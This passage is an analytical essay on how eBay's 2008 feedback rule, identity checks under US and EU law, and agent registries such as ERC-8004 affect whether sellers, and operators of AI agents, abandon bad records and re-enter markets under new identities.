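Before eBay made bad feedback easier to give, a buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one in return. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) examined all electronics sales on eBay from July 2007 to July 2009. Before the change, when a buyer left a negative or neutral rating first, the seller gave one back 37 percent of the time and usually left no rating otherwise. Of the sellers who responded, nearly nine in ten gave a bad rating. But when the seller rated first and the buyer complained later, just 8 percent of sellers had given a bad rating. The buyers were dissatisfied in both cases, so most of the bad ratings that sellers gave after complaints were probably retaliation.

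Buyers had reason to care about their own ratings. Many also sold on eBay, which combined the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller, and sellers could refuse buyers with poor records. Klein and colleagues report that some buyers waited until just before the feedback deadline to leave a negative rating, so that the seller had little time to respond.

In May 2007 eBay added anonymous ratings of one to five stars for the item's description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. It published only averages, so sellers could not tell who had given them a low score. The ordinary ratings remained more prominent and still showed the buyer's name. In January 2008 eBay announced that, starting in May, sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none. eBay explained that fear of retaliation had made some buyers reluctant to hold sellers accountable.

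Complaints rose immediately. Klein and colleagues looked at the quarter of users in their sample who received feedback mainly as sellers. These sellers' share of positive ratings dropped by about 0.7 percentage points right after the change, while the share for users who mainly bought stayed the same. Many of the new complaints were about sales made before the change, so worse service afterward can't explain them.

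In the condition c + N < L, the new rule raised L, the income lost by keeping a damaged account, for sellers who had relied on threats. It did not make new accounts more expensive, so re-entry should have become more attractive to these sellers.

### Better service and no more exits

In May 2007, Klein and colleagues drew 3,000 users from each of five eBay categories, including laptops, model trains and trading cards. They downloaded the feedback pages of 14,937 users 18 times, ending in July 2009. They measured service by the anonymous star ratings, because buyers could leave these without fear of retaliation both before and after the change. eBay showed a seller's average only if she had received at least ten star ratings in a year, and about 5,200 of the users met that threshold at some point.

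The average rating rose from 4.71 stars to 4.76. Most sellers had similar averages, so even this small increase would move a seller from about the 40th percentile of the earlier distribution to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars, compared with 0.03 for the others, but still ended up with lower ratings.

Klein and colleagues counted users as gone after the last ordinary rating they received during the study. Before the change, 1.19 percent of sellers left each month. They estimate that the change raised this rate by 0.04 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Among sellers with below-median ratings, 1.81 percent left each month, and the estimated increase was 0.01 points. These sellers were always more likely to leave than the others, but the change did not noticeably widen the gap.

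They conclude that existing sellers behaved better and were not replaced by better ones, so the change reduced moral hazard rather than adverse selection. They argue that sellers lost less by improving than they would have by giving up trade on eBay. As support, they cite 470 negative comments from before the change. About 43 percent mentioned poor communication and 12 percent slow shipping, both of which a seller can easily fix. However, 38 percent came from buyers who had received nothing. An honest seller who forgot a parcel can send it at little expense, but a seller who never meant to send one loses the whole profit from the fraud if she reforms.

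The exit estimate is also less precise than "no change" suggests. Its 95 percent confidence interval extends to an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in the monthly exit rate. Among 5,000 sellers, about 60 would have left in an ordinary month before eBay's change, and an increase to about 80 would be consistent with the data.

### Weak sellers who sold less

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan also find that service improved. Low star ratings fell by 19 percent and disputes by 17 percent. But they attribute much of the improvement to weak sellers leaving or losing market share.

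Before the change, each retaliation by a seller in one half-year was associated with 18 fewer sales by that seller in the next half-year, compared with about 73 fewer after the change. The average seller made only 30 sales in six months, so these estimates must mainly reflect large sellers.

They compared the three months before the change with the three months after to estimate how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from a better mix of sellers. They illustrate the method with two sellers. At first, one makes 40 percent of all sales and disappoints 10 percent of her buyers, while the other makes 60 percent and disappoints 5 percent, so together they disappoint 7 percent. After the change, the first seller's share falls to 20 percent and the second disappoints only 1 percent of her buyers, so the total falls to 2.8 percent. If only the market shares had changed,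 the total would have fallen to 6 percent, so the better mix explains 1 point of the 4.2-point improvement, or 24 percent. If only conduct had changed, the total would have fallen to 4.6 percent, so the mix explains the remaining 1.8 points, or 43 percent.

Both calculations are legitimate, so the method gives a range. For electronics, the change in market shares accounts for 49 to 77 percent of the improvement, depending on the calculation and the measure of service (low stars, bad ratings or complaints). Versions that use a shorter window or adjust for earlier trends give estimates from 42 to 97 percent.

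The new feedback rule may not have caused all of this shift. According to Internet News' *eBay Sellers' Boycott*, eBay also announced that it would place sellers with the best feedback higher in search results, and it cut listing fees while raising commissions. Weak sellers might have lost sales even without the new feedback rule, because fewer buyers would have seen their listings.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan also report that more sellers left. They counted a seller as gone after three months without a sale or, in another version, after six. One version gives an increase of 1.6 percentage points and the other 16.5, but their text and table match these figures to opposite versions. In the table, the larger figure is for six months, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the exit rate would otherwise have kept falling by about 4 points every month, which adds up to more than 50 points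 in a year. No exit rate can fall that fast for long, and a slower underlying fall would make the estimated increase smaller.

### Sellers who had made buyers withdraw complaints

Under eBay's old rules, a buyer and seller could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. Some sellers used this to erase complaints. When a buyer gave them a negative rating, they retaliated with one of their own and then offered to cancel both. *Reciprocity in Online Markets* (Ye, 2013), a University of Maryland dissertation, examines what these sellers did when eBay ended both mutual withdrawals and negative ratings for buyers in May 2008.

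Ye started with 2,890 sellers who had at least 500 lifetime ratings and found 221 who had cancelled complaints in this way between July and September 2007. He matched 198 of them with 198 similar sellers who had not. The two groups looked almost the same to buyers, with 99.4 and 99.6 percent positive ratings. When the cancelled complaints are included, 1.49 percent of the first group's feedback was negative, compared with 0.47 percent of the second's.

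A year later, under the new rules, negative feedback had risen from 0.47 to 0.87 percent for the ordinary sellers, but only from 1.49 to 1.54 percent for those who had forced withdrawals. Ye reasons that buyers had become more willing to complain about both groups, so the second group's much smaller increase means its service improved. The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *eBay Tips the Scales* (2014) describes these sellers as "ugly" rather than "bad", meaning they could serve buyers well but had chosen not to.

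The evidence for this is moderate. The difference between the two increases is significant only at the 10 percent level when Ye compares sellers' averages, though it is clearer in his analysis of individual ratings. He also chose the first group because its sellers had received complaints in the summer of 2007. Some had probably just had a bad summer and would have done better the next year under any rules. There is some evidence against this explanation, since 98 sellers who had persuaded buyers to withdraw complaints without retaliating, often by offering a refund, showed no comparable improvement. But a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in a group that small.

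### Why the findings differ

| | Klein and colleagues | Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan | Ye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | About 5,000 who listed an item in May 2007 and later had enough star ratings | Everyone who sold electronics | 396 with at least 500 lifetime ratings |
| Period | 2008 for exits, 2007–2009 for service | July 2007 to July 2009 | July–September of 2007 and 2008 |
| Definition of exit | No further ratings, even as a buyer | No sale for three or six months | Not measured |
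| Exits after the change | No detectable increase | Increase of 1.6 or 16.5 points | Not measured |

All three studies find that sellers who stayed gave better service. The first two define exit differently and cover different sellers. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan object that anyone in Klein and colleagues' sample at the time of the change had already been on eBay for a year, and that such sellers rarely leave. Their own data include people who sell a single item, such as an old phone, and stop. Under their three-month definition, a seller who pauses for four months has left, but Klein and colleagues don't count her as gone if she returns before the study ends. They also never count someone as gone who stops selling but still buys on eBay.

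The larger disagreement is over whether a weak seller who stays but sells less counts as replaced. Klein and colleagues looked for replacement mainly in the exit rate, while Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan also count a loss of market share. When Hui and colleagues applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, changes in market share still accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the improvement.

Klein and colleagues tested whether sellers became less active and report no effect. But they measured activity by the average number of star ratings a seller had received per month over the past year, so a sudden drop in sales would appear as a gradual decline. Their figures show such a decline for sellers with below-median ratings, who averaged about 39 star ratings a month. That number was steady before the change and fell by 0.6 every month afterward. It did not fall for better-rated sellers.

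The results therefore conflict less than the conclusions do. Established sellers did not leave in large numbers, those who stayed served buyers better, and the weaker ones probably lost some business. The estimates that cover small and occasional sellers are too unstable to show whether those sellers left more often.

### What hidden re-entry would change

None of these researchers followed owners to new accounts. Klein and colleagues tracked users who changed their usernames, so they did not mistake name changes for exits, but they had no data on newly opened accounts.

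A seller who abandons one account for another is counted as having left, so Klein and colleagues' result also limits how much re-entry the new rule can have caused. If at most 20 more sellers in 5,000 left each month, the rule can have led no more than 20 to leave and start again, unless departures for other reasons fell at the same time. This limit doesn't cover sellers who moved their sales to a new account but kept buying through the old one, because they would still count as active. The result is also weak evidence about young accounts, whose owners have the least to lose by starting over.

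Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan distinguish between sellers behaving better and the mix of sellers improving, and re-entry would blur that distinction. Suppose a careless seller closes her account, opens another and starts packing properly. They would count a bad seller leaving and a good one arriving, although the same person had improved. If she stayed careless, they would count her exit as an improvement, although her new customers were still getting poor service. Their data include sales by new accounts, so the overall fall in disputes suggests that returning sellers did not cancel out the gains.

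Bad sellers who returned under new accounts could also worsen newcomers' ratings. Sellers with fewer than 12 sales in the past year received more bad ratings for several months after the change, and their ratings began to recover after about half a year. Some of them may have been bad sellers using new accounts, but bad ratings would also have risen if buyers who had been afraid to complain started doing so. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan suggest that ratings recovered because bad small sellers left and better ones entered. eBay could test whether sellers had returned by checking whether the extra complaints concerned accounts opened after May 2008, and whether those accounts shared addresses or bank details with closed ones.

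The Maryland research is the most exposed to this problem. Its first version, *The Good, The Bad, or the Ugly?* (Ye, Gao and Viswanathan, 2009), compares ordinary sellers with sellers who boycotted eBay for a week in February 2008 to protest the new rules and fees. The boycotters had withdrawn complaints about five times as often as ordinary sellers. Ye and colleagues kept only sellers with feedback both before and after the change, which removed 155 of the 586 boycotters (26 percent) but 241 of the 3,278 ordinary sellers (7 percent).

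Some of the missing boycotters may have been too new to have earlier feedback, and others may have moved to rival auction sites, as some sellers reportedly did. Ye and colleagues note that a seller whose account eBay had closed could register again quite easily. If many of the 155 did so, the comparison missed the sellers who had changed names while still including those who had reformed.

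## What identity checks do to re-entry

Many marketplaces now ask sellers to prove their identity. This makes it harder for a returning seller to open a new account, which raises the account cost c, and it may reveal that the applicant has sold there before.

### How a marketplace ties an account to a person

Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes the checks that every new seller on Amazon must pass. Applicants submit government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Amazon compares these with other databases where it can, uses software to look for forgeries, and checks images or video to see whether the applicant is the person on the document. Human reviewers are also involved. Each kind of check creates a different obstacle for someone who wants to return unnoticed:

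| Check | What a returning seller would need | What could give her away |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A document in another name | A name, birth date or document number from a closed account |
| Bank account | Another account that can receive her income | A bank account that the marketplace has paid before |
| Tax number | A new company or another person's number | A number already on file |
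| Address | Somewhere else to receive post | An address that a closed account used |
| Live check | Another person willing to appear on camera | A face that matches an earlier applicant's |

The last column matters only if the marketplace compares each applicant with its old records. A genuine passport proves that its owner exists, but not that she has never sold there before. The comparison may wrongly link two honest sellers who share a flat. It may also miss a dishonest seller who forms a new company with its own tax number, so the marketplace also has to know who is behind each company. After an account opens, Amazon continues to look for connections to sellers it has removed, and may ask the owner to prove her identity again.

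In the earlier example, the marketplace would have to recognize and reject more than 11 of every 12 attempts to make re-entry unprofitable. Suppose that the returning seller uses a different identity for each application, pays c each time, and is rejected with probability p. She will need 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so a new account will cost her an average of c/(1 − p). In the example, c was $100, the newcomer penalty N was $1,200, and keeping the damaged account would have cost her $2,400. Re-entry therefore stops being profitable once the new account costs more than $1,200, or 12 times c. Rejecting half of her attempts would only raise that cost from $100 to $200.

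Honest beginners can pass an identity check more easily than returning sellers can, whereas both have to pay the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model. A beginner has her own passport and bank account, so the check mainly takes her time, but a seller whom the marketplace would recognise has to obtain someone else's identity.

### What American law requires

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 27, 2023, requires online marketplaces in the United States to identify their larger sellers. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines these as sellers who, within twelve consecutive months of the past two years, made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer products and took in at least $5,000. A marketplace only has to count sales on its own site for which it processed the payment.

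A seller who crosses the threshold has ten days to provide a bank account number, a tax number, a working email address and a phone number. An individual must also give her name, and a company must supply either an identity document for someone acting on its behalf or an official record with its name and address. The marketplace then has ten days to verify the information. It can use any method that reliably establishes that the details are valid, belong to the seller or her representative, and are not stolen or forged. It may presume that information in a valid government tax document is correct.

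Sellers must confirm at least once a year that their details are current. If a seller doesn't cooperate, the marketplace must warn her and, after ten more days, suspend her sales. Buyers must be able to see the name, address and contact details of any covered seller who takes in $20,000 or more a year.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act with the states, says Congress wanted to make sellers easier to identify and to deter trade in stolen, counterfeit and unsafe goods. The Act is less suited to stopping sellers from escaping bad ratings, because the checks come late. A seller who changed accounts every 25 sales, about when buyers in Hui and colleagues' simulation could recognise a poor seller, could use up eight accounts in her first 200 sales. Most new eBay sellers never get near the threshold, with about eight sales in their first year. Used goods don't count towards it,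 so Swanson could have sold vintage postcards indefinitely without a check.

The Act defines a seller as a person, so sales through several accounts presumably count together. But the marketplace can add them up only if it knows the accounts have the same owner. Senators Durbin and Cassidy (2025) asked the FTC in a letter whether it was considering rules for businesses that split their sales among several sellers to stay below the thresholds.

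The Act also prohibits marketplaces from using data for other purposes if they collected it solely to comply with the Act, unless a law requires that use. A marketplace that asks for tax numbers only because of the Act may therefore not be allowed to search them for people who left after bad feedback. One that already collected the numbers for its own reasons would have more freedom to do so.

Enforcement started slowly. The FTC can seek a penalty for each violation, which its guidance put at $50,120, but Durbin and Cassidy wrote in August 2025 that they had seen no sign of investigation or enforcement in the Act's first two years. The first case, against the shopping site Temu, came the following month. Temu agreed to pay $2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations* (2025). The FTC alleged that Temu had left required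 seller information off some pages, made it hard to find on others, and not given buyers a phone line for reporting suspicious activity. The case did not concern whether Temu had verified its sellers' identities.

### What European law requires

The European Union's rule applies from the first sale. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, covers traders, meaning people and firms that sell as a business. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the marketplace must obtain:

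- a name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic identification;
- payment account details;
- the trader's number in a trade register, if it has one;
- a promise to sell only goods and services that comply with EU law.

The marketplace must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable and complete, by checking free official databases or asking the trader for supporting documents. Marketplaces had twelve months from February 17, 2024 to obtain the same information from existing traders, and had to suspend those who did not provide it. CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from Ireland's consumer protection authority, notes that small and micro-sized platforms are exempt.

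These checks come early, but the marketplace must delete the information six months after its contract with the trader ends. A seller with a bad record could wait seven months and apply again in her own name, and the marketplace might have nothing left to compare her details with. It may still hold information collected for other reasons, such as tax records, but Article 30 does not provide a long-term record of who has left. Neither law forbids a second account. Each requires the marketplace to find out who a seller is but lets it decide whether she may start again.

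### Suspended accounts

Official counts of sellers suspended or removed after the American law took effect come from 46 companies that replied to Senator Durbin's staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Releases Data on How His INFORM Consumers Act Has Impacted Online Marketplaces* reports that the companies suspended nearly 40,000 high-volume sellers for violating the Act and later reinstated nearly 20,000 of them. They also suspended or removed nearly three million smaller accounts for selling stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods.

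Fox 32 Chicago's *Nearly 3 million online seller accounts removed under federal law* credits the Act with the nearly three million removals. But those accounts belonged to sellers below the threshold, whom the Act does not require marketplaces to identify. Marketplaces also removed counterfeiters before 2023, and without a count for earlier years we can't tell whether they now remove more. Some of the three million accounts may also belong to the same people returning under other names.

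The roughly 20,000 high-volume sellers who were not reinstated count as exits here, at least for now. Some may have been criminals who could not prove who they were. Others may have decided that the paperwork was not worth the trouble, or moved their stock to new accounts that had not yet reached 200 sales. The count includes all three groups, although the Act would have worked as intended for the first and failed for the last.

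There appears to be no causal evidence on how either law affected seller numbers, exits, fraud or ratings. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Bill Cassidy were still asking the FTC whether large numbers of sellers had left particular marketplaces, and Durbin's office put a similar question to Amazon. Researchers could study the American law by comparing sellers of new goods with sellers of used goods before and after June 2023, or by checking whether unusually many accounts stop at 190 or 195 sales, just below the law's threshold. A fall in the number of accounts would be hard to interpret, because one owner closing four spare accounts would look the same as four owners leaving.

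### Amazon's blocked applications

Amazon published a longer series of counts, covering attempts by "bad actors" to open selling accounts that it stopped before they could list a product. Amazon's *2022 Brand Protection Report* gives the first three figures and Amazon's *2023 Brand Protection Report* the last:

| Year | Blocked attempts |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 million |
| 2021 | 2.5 million |
| 2022 | More than 800,000 |
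| 2023 | More than 700,000 |

Amazon's *Brand Protection Report* (2025) describes the checks but gives no count of blocked attempts for 2024, and the 2026 report gives none for 2025.

Amazon said the decline came about because its checks, which by 2022 included video calls with applicants, discouraged people from trying. That is plausible, and the INFORM Consumers Act can't have been the main cause, because most of the decline came before it took effect.

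But a count of blocked attempts leaves out everyone who got through. Suppose, with invented detection rates, that Amazon caught 95 percent of bad applications in 2020 and only half in 2023. With 6 million attempts blocked in 2020, about 316,000 would have succeeded. With 700,000 blocked in 2023, another 700,000 would have succeeded. The number of bad sellers getting in would have more than doubled while the published count fell by 88 percent. If Amazon had instead caught 95 percent in both years, the number getting in would have fallen to about 37,000.

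The decline could also come from a change in what Amazon counts. Amazon does not explain in these reports how it counts an attempt, so if one person's program submits the same application a thousand times, that might count as a thousand attempts or one. A filter that blocks such programs before they reach the application form could remove millions of attempts from the count without changing how many people want to cheat.

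The series also does not measure re-entry, because the applicants include counterfeiters who had never sold on Amazon as well as people it had already removed. Amazon could publish a separate count of the people it had removed, at least those it recognises. It would also help to know how many accounts Amazon later closed because the owner had used a false identity to get in.

### The price of a ready-made identity

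People who can't pass a check themselves can sometimes buy an account that has already passed one. The price of such an account gives a rough idea of the account cost for a seller who would otherwise be recognised. EcomCrew's *The Underground Market for Secondhand Amazon Seller Accounts*, a trade blog's summary of an investigation by the news site Insider, reports that brokers were asking a few hundred dollars for fairly new accounts and thousands for accounts several years old with a sales history.

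These are asking prices from around 2022, so they may be out of date. Some buyers had legitimate reasons to want an account, such as taking over a whole business or getting a larger storage allowance in Amazon's warehouses. An account may also be worth less to its buyer than it seems, because Amazon generally does not allow transfers and may close the account.

Still, a few hundred dollars is little compared with the roughly $4,800 in revenue that the average seller lost after moving from Evolution to Agora. On ordinary marketplaces, the comparison depends on how much a seller sells before her new account catches up with her old one. In the postcard experiment, buyers paid new accounts about 7.5 percent less. If a seller would have made $4,000 in sales at her old prices during that time, she loses $300, and a $300 identity doubles the cost of starting over. If she would have made $100,000,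 she loses $7,500, and the identity adds only 4 percent.

A fixed price for a new identity therefore deters small sellers more than large ones, just as a fixed entry fee deters poor players more than rich ones in Friedman and Resnick's example. The American thresholds make the mismatch worse because they exempt the small sellers whom a few hundred dollars might have stopped.

An older account can also reduce the newcomer penalty, because it comes with a record. Suppose a new account costs $300 and an old one $3,000. The extra $2,700 equals the 7.5 percent penalty on $36,000 of sales, so a seller who expected to sell more than that before buyers trusted her would save money by buying the old account. Re-entry would then cost her about $3,000 however much she sold. The comparison is rough because the penalty figure comes from eBay auctions and the prices are for Amazon accounts.

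The prices of ready-made accounts could also help explain Amazon's falling counts. If checks became harder to pass, these accounts should have become scarcer and more expensive, but if sellers became better at evading the checks, prices should have stayed the same or fallen. Demand affects prices too, so a researcher would also want to know how many accounts were sold.

Brokers were still supplying seller accounts in 2025. Amazon reports that it worked with Chinese police that year to detain 151 brokers who had recruited or deceived people into opening accounts. In some schemes, brokers pay real people for the use of their identities and then sell the accounts to others. The documents are genuine and the face matches, so a check at registration may find nothing wrong. This is one reason Amazon continues to monitor accounts after they open.

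### What checks cost honest people

The Senate figures suggest that identity checks often catch the wrong people. About half of the high-volume sellers whom marketplaces suspended under the Act later met its requirements and were reinstated. Many of them were probably honest sellers who had missed an email or sent the wrong document, and they could not make sales while suspended. A small shop suspended in December could lose more money than it would from a long run of bad ratings.

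Identity checks may deter some honest sellers from applying, because a person who sells a few handmade items a month has little to gain from sending a stranger her passport. The American thresholds exempt her, but they also exempt small-scale cheats. Article 30 exempts private individuals who are not in business, but sets no minimum number of sales for traders. American law also lets sellers who have no bank account give the name of whoever receives their payments.

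Sellers lose privacy as well. Many work from home, so a rule that lets buyers see a business address may reveal where they live. Under the American Act, a seller with only a home address can ask the marketplace to show just her country and state. Article 30 has no such exception, and marketplaces must show a trader's name, address, telephone number and email address alongside the goods.

The information that marketplaces collect is also what an impostor needs. EcomCrew describes fraudsters who sold on Amazon under strangers' names and addresses. One victim, who sold car accessories, found parcels of women's clothing on his porch, returned by another seller's unhappy customers. Other victims received hundreds of returns. Both laws require marketplaces to store the information securely, but someone who sells on five sites has to trust all five, and a leak from any of them could supply identities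 for new fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks may increase this danger by making a real person's details more valuable.

### Verified pseudonyms

A marketplace can hold a seller to one account without publishing her name. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, develops Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier into a system for online communities. As in their scheme, people prove who they are in private and appear in public under a lasting pseudonym. The system attaches a person's good standing to a digital credential, which she can't sell or move to a new account but can take to other communities that accept it.

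Makridis also pays much more attention to the risk of punishing the wrong person. Losing a lasting identity is a severe punishment, so anyone facing it should receive notice and reasons, be able to appeal, and have a way to regain their standing.

His model builds on Friedman and Resnick's, so c and N again deter misbehaviour, together with the chance of detection. He also includes the trouble of joining, which keeps some honest people away. A good identity system should therefore make it much harder to replace an identity but only slightly harder to get the first one.

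The paper makes a theoretical argument about harassment and fake accounts in online discussion, not sales. Its main real-world example is a warning from a different system, in which South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted comments and to keep the information. The number of comments fell, but there was no convincing evidence that abusive or illegal posts became much rarer. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the rule, partly because storing so much personal information exposed users to leaks and misuse. A system that kept less information might have deterred fewer people from commenting, but the Korean case can't show whether it would have reduced abuse.

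On a marketplace, verified pseudonyms would suit small and private sellers best. European traders could not rely on them alone, since Article 30 requires marketplaces to show traders' names to buyers. A non-transferable credential would also make an established account harder to sell, but the owner could still rent it out. To prevent that, the marketplace would have to check periodically that the person using the account is the one who registered it, and honest sellers would have to go through those checks too.

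## How far the findings carry over to AI agents

An identity check ties a marketplace account to a person, but an AI agent has no passport, face or date of birth. It is an AI model with instructions, stored notes and tools, running on someone's computers. The operator can copy the agent, swap any of its parts, or stop it and start it again. So whether a bad record follows an agent through a restart depends on which part of the agent the record describes.

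### What an agent's record can be attached to

Ramil and Al Kafi (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, list four things that could identify an agent: the design and origin of its model, its measured behaviour over time, a cryptographic key, and a link to a human who answers for it. An account on a marketplace is a fifth. They differ in what an operator has to replace to lose a bad record, and in who bears the record afterwards:

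| Record attached to | How the operator can shed it | Who still bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Key or wallet | Generate a new key | Nobody |
| Marketplace account | Open another account | Nobody, unless the marketplace links the two |
| Model version | Switch to another model | Everyone else who uses that version |
| Measured behaviour | Change the model or its instructions | Any agent that happens to behave alike |
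| Verified operator | Form a new company or borrow an identity | All of the operator's other agents |

A record attached to a model version works like a product review. It may help people choose a model, but thousands of operators may use the same one, so it does little to restrain any of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for instances, meaning individual running copies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that such an identifier, unlike an ordinary login, could connect an agent to the helper agents it creates and to the parties it has harmed. But a restarted copy is a new instance, so the identifier helps after a restart only if it also leads to the operator.

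An agent can also change while keeping its record. In an online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model. An operator could earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

### What a public register shows

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, in use since January 2026, sets out how to keep registers of AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone but its owner or authorised operator can rate it. Each entry is a digital token that the owner can sell, along with any good record the agent has built up. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that an entry gives an agent only a "protocol identity", not an "economic identity", meaning a person or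 firm that would bear the consequences of misconduct.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Most were not working agents. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description that named at least one service. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the chain's total, and the largest transaction created 182.

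Nobody has measured how many agents each operator runs. The top 1 percent of wallets on Ethereum held 58.5 percent of the agents, but some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Wallet counts can also understate how many agents an operator runs, because one operator can use a separate wallet for every agent. In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a running count that covers more blockchains, showed 2,361,344 registrations and 2,067,164 distinct owner addresses, or 1.14 agents per address. Those addresses could belong to two million people with one agent each or to a few firms that created two million wallets.

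The ratings are less reliable than the registrations. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7 percent of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Posting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. One perfect score was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100.

Many reviewers also appear to work together. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. They made up 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, since an exchange may be the first to fund many unrelated customers. But some cases are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave perfect scores to ten agents,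 and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings. In ASPERN's December count, ten addresses wrote 34 percent of all ratings, and 92 percent of rated agents had only one rater.

An operator on these registers may be able to get a clean record without abandoning an agent, by registering it on another blockchain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* reports that its author, a developer, has one agent on three blockchains with three separate scores, and that nothing on the ledgers shows the scores belong to the same agent. Xiong and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

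No one appears to have measured re-entry by AI agents. A study would need to identify agents that earned bad ratings from real customers, then search for their operators under new entries. These registers contain few such agents. Very little money is at stake, too. Among agents on Base that had received payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median total was 70 cents. An operator earning that little has almost no financial reason to replace a bad record.

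### The re-entry condition for an agent

Where agents do earn real money, re-entry pays under the same condition as for human sellers, c + N < L, but each of the three terms may be larger or smaller for agents.

The account cost c is close to zero on an open register, where a new identity requires a new key and a transaction fee. On a marketplace that checks passports and bank accounts, the operator has to pass the same checks whether a person or an agent runs the shop. How easily a seller can get a new identity therefore depends on the platform, and using an agent doesn't automatically make it easier on Amazon.

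The newcomer penalty N is harder to predict for agents. A human seller who starts over has to live on the new account's income. An agent that does small digital jobs may cost pennies to run, so its operator can charge almost nothing until it has ratings. The operator can also run ten copies at once, each earning its own record, which Friedman and Resnick's model rules out by allowing each player only one partner at a time. Where ratings cost a fraction of a cent and need no purchase, the operator can post fake ones.

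However, ten copies of an agent may have to share the orders that one would have received. Buyers may also become more suspicious. The 8 percent premium for Swanson's old eBay account comes from a market where most new sellers were presumably honest. In Wibral's experiment, buyers trusted apparent newcomers less when most of them were old sellers with erased ratings. If buyers learn that most new agents are old ones under new identities, N should rise, including for honest new operators.

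L, the income lost by keeping a damaged account, may be larger for agents if their customers are also software. Many eBay buyers probably never saw the complaints against Swanson's new accounts, but a program can read an agent's entire history before every purchase. Bad feedback would then lose the agent more sales, which would make opening a new account more attractive.

A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to a well-rated agent. Gatta and colleagues calculate when this happens, assuming that reputations change very slowly. Suppose an operator's agent handles customers' money for a fee of 2 percent per month and could steal all the money. If the operator values next month's income at 99 percent of this month's, the future fees are worth about twice the money the agent handles in a month, so a better reputation makes theft less attractive.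 If the operator values next month's income at only 95 percent of this month's, the future fees are worth 40 percent of that money, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive.

Human sellers often keep their accounts even when opening new ones might benefit them. In Yamagishi and Matsuda's experiment, 38 percent of students never changed their names, although new names were free. Some people find starting over too much effort, and others are attached to a name or feel bad about cheating. Portland's hosts also could not move their homes. An AI agent's operator can automate the whole restart, and an agent that sells translations has no street address, though one that sells furniture still has a warehouse. The 3.4 percent of poorly rated Portland homes that researchers found listed again is therefore a poor forecast for agents. The rate for agents could well be higher, but no data show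 by how much.

### An illustration: ten accounts in reserve

The following example combines figures from different markets to show how reserve accounts change the calculation. It is not an estimate for any real market.

A seller who saves $120 on each order by sending nothing would gain $3,000 through one account if buyers caught on after 25 orders, the number that buyers in Hui and colleagues' simulation needed to recognise a poor seller. She would then have to start over with a new account and would lose $4,800 through lower prices while it caught up, if she lost as much as the average seller who moved from Evolution to Agora. The fraud would leave her $1,800 worse off than staying honest.

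An operator could also build ten accounts before cheating anyone. The Evolution sellers lost so much because all their business went through the new account for twelve weeks. This operator can keep selling at full price through a main account and use each reserve account only for the sales needed to build its record. If 25 sales are enough, and each brings in $14 less than usual (about what the Evolution sellers lost per order), a reserve account costs $350 and ten cost $3,500. Cheating through all ten brings in $30,000, for a net gain of $26,500.

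| | One seller, one restart | Operator with ten reserve accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of new records | $4,800 | $3,500 |
| Net result | −$1,800 | +$26,500 |

The result depends on how much the operator must spend to build each record. If every reserve account needed the full twelve weeks at the usual volume of sales, ten would cost $48,000 and the operator would lose $18,000. The fraud stops being profitable once a trusted record costs $3,000, the cost of about 215 sales at a $14 discount each. Buyers could require longer records, or refuse to count small orders as evidence that an agent will be honest with large ones.

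The marketplace could also link the accounts and close all ten after the first fraud, in which case the operator would have spent $3,500 to gain $3,000. A human seller could hold ten accounts too, but she would have to pack and post 250 orders to build them. An agent that provides a digital service could do the equivalent work in far less time if it found 250 customers.

### AI sellers that could erase their ratings

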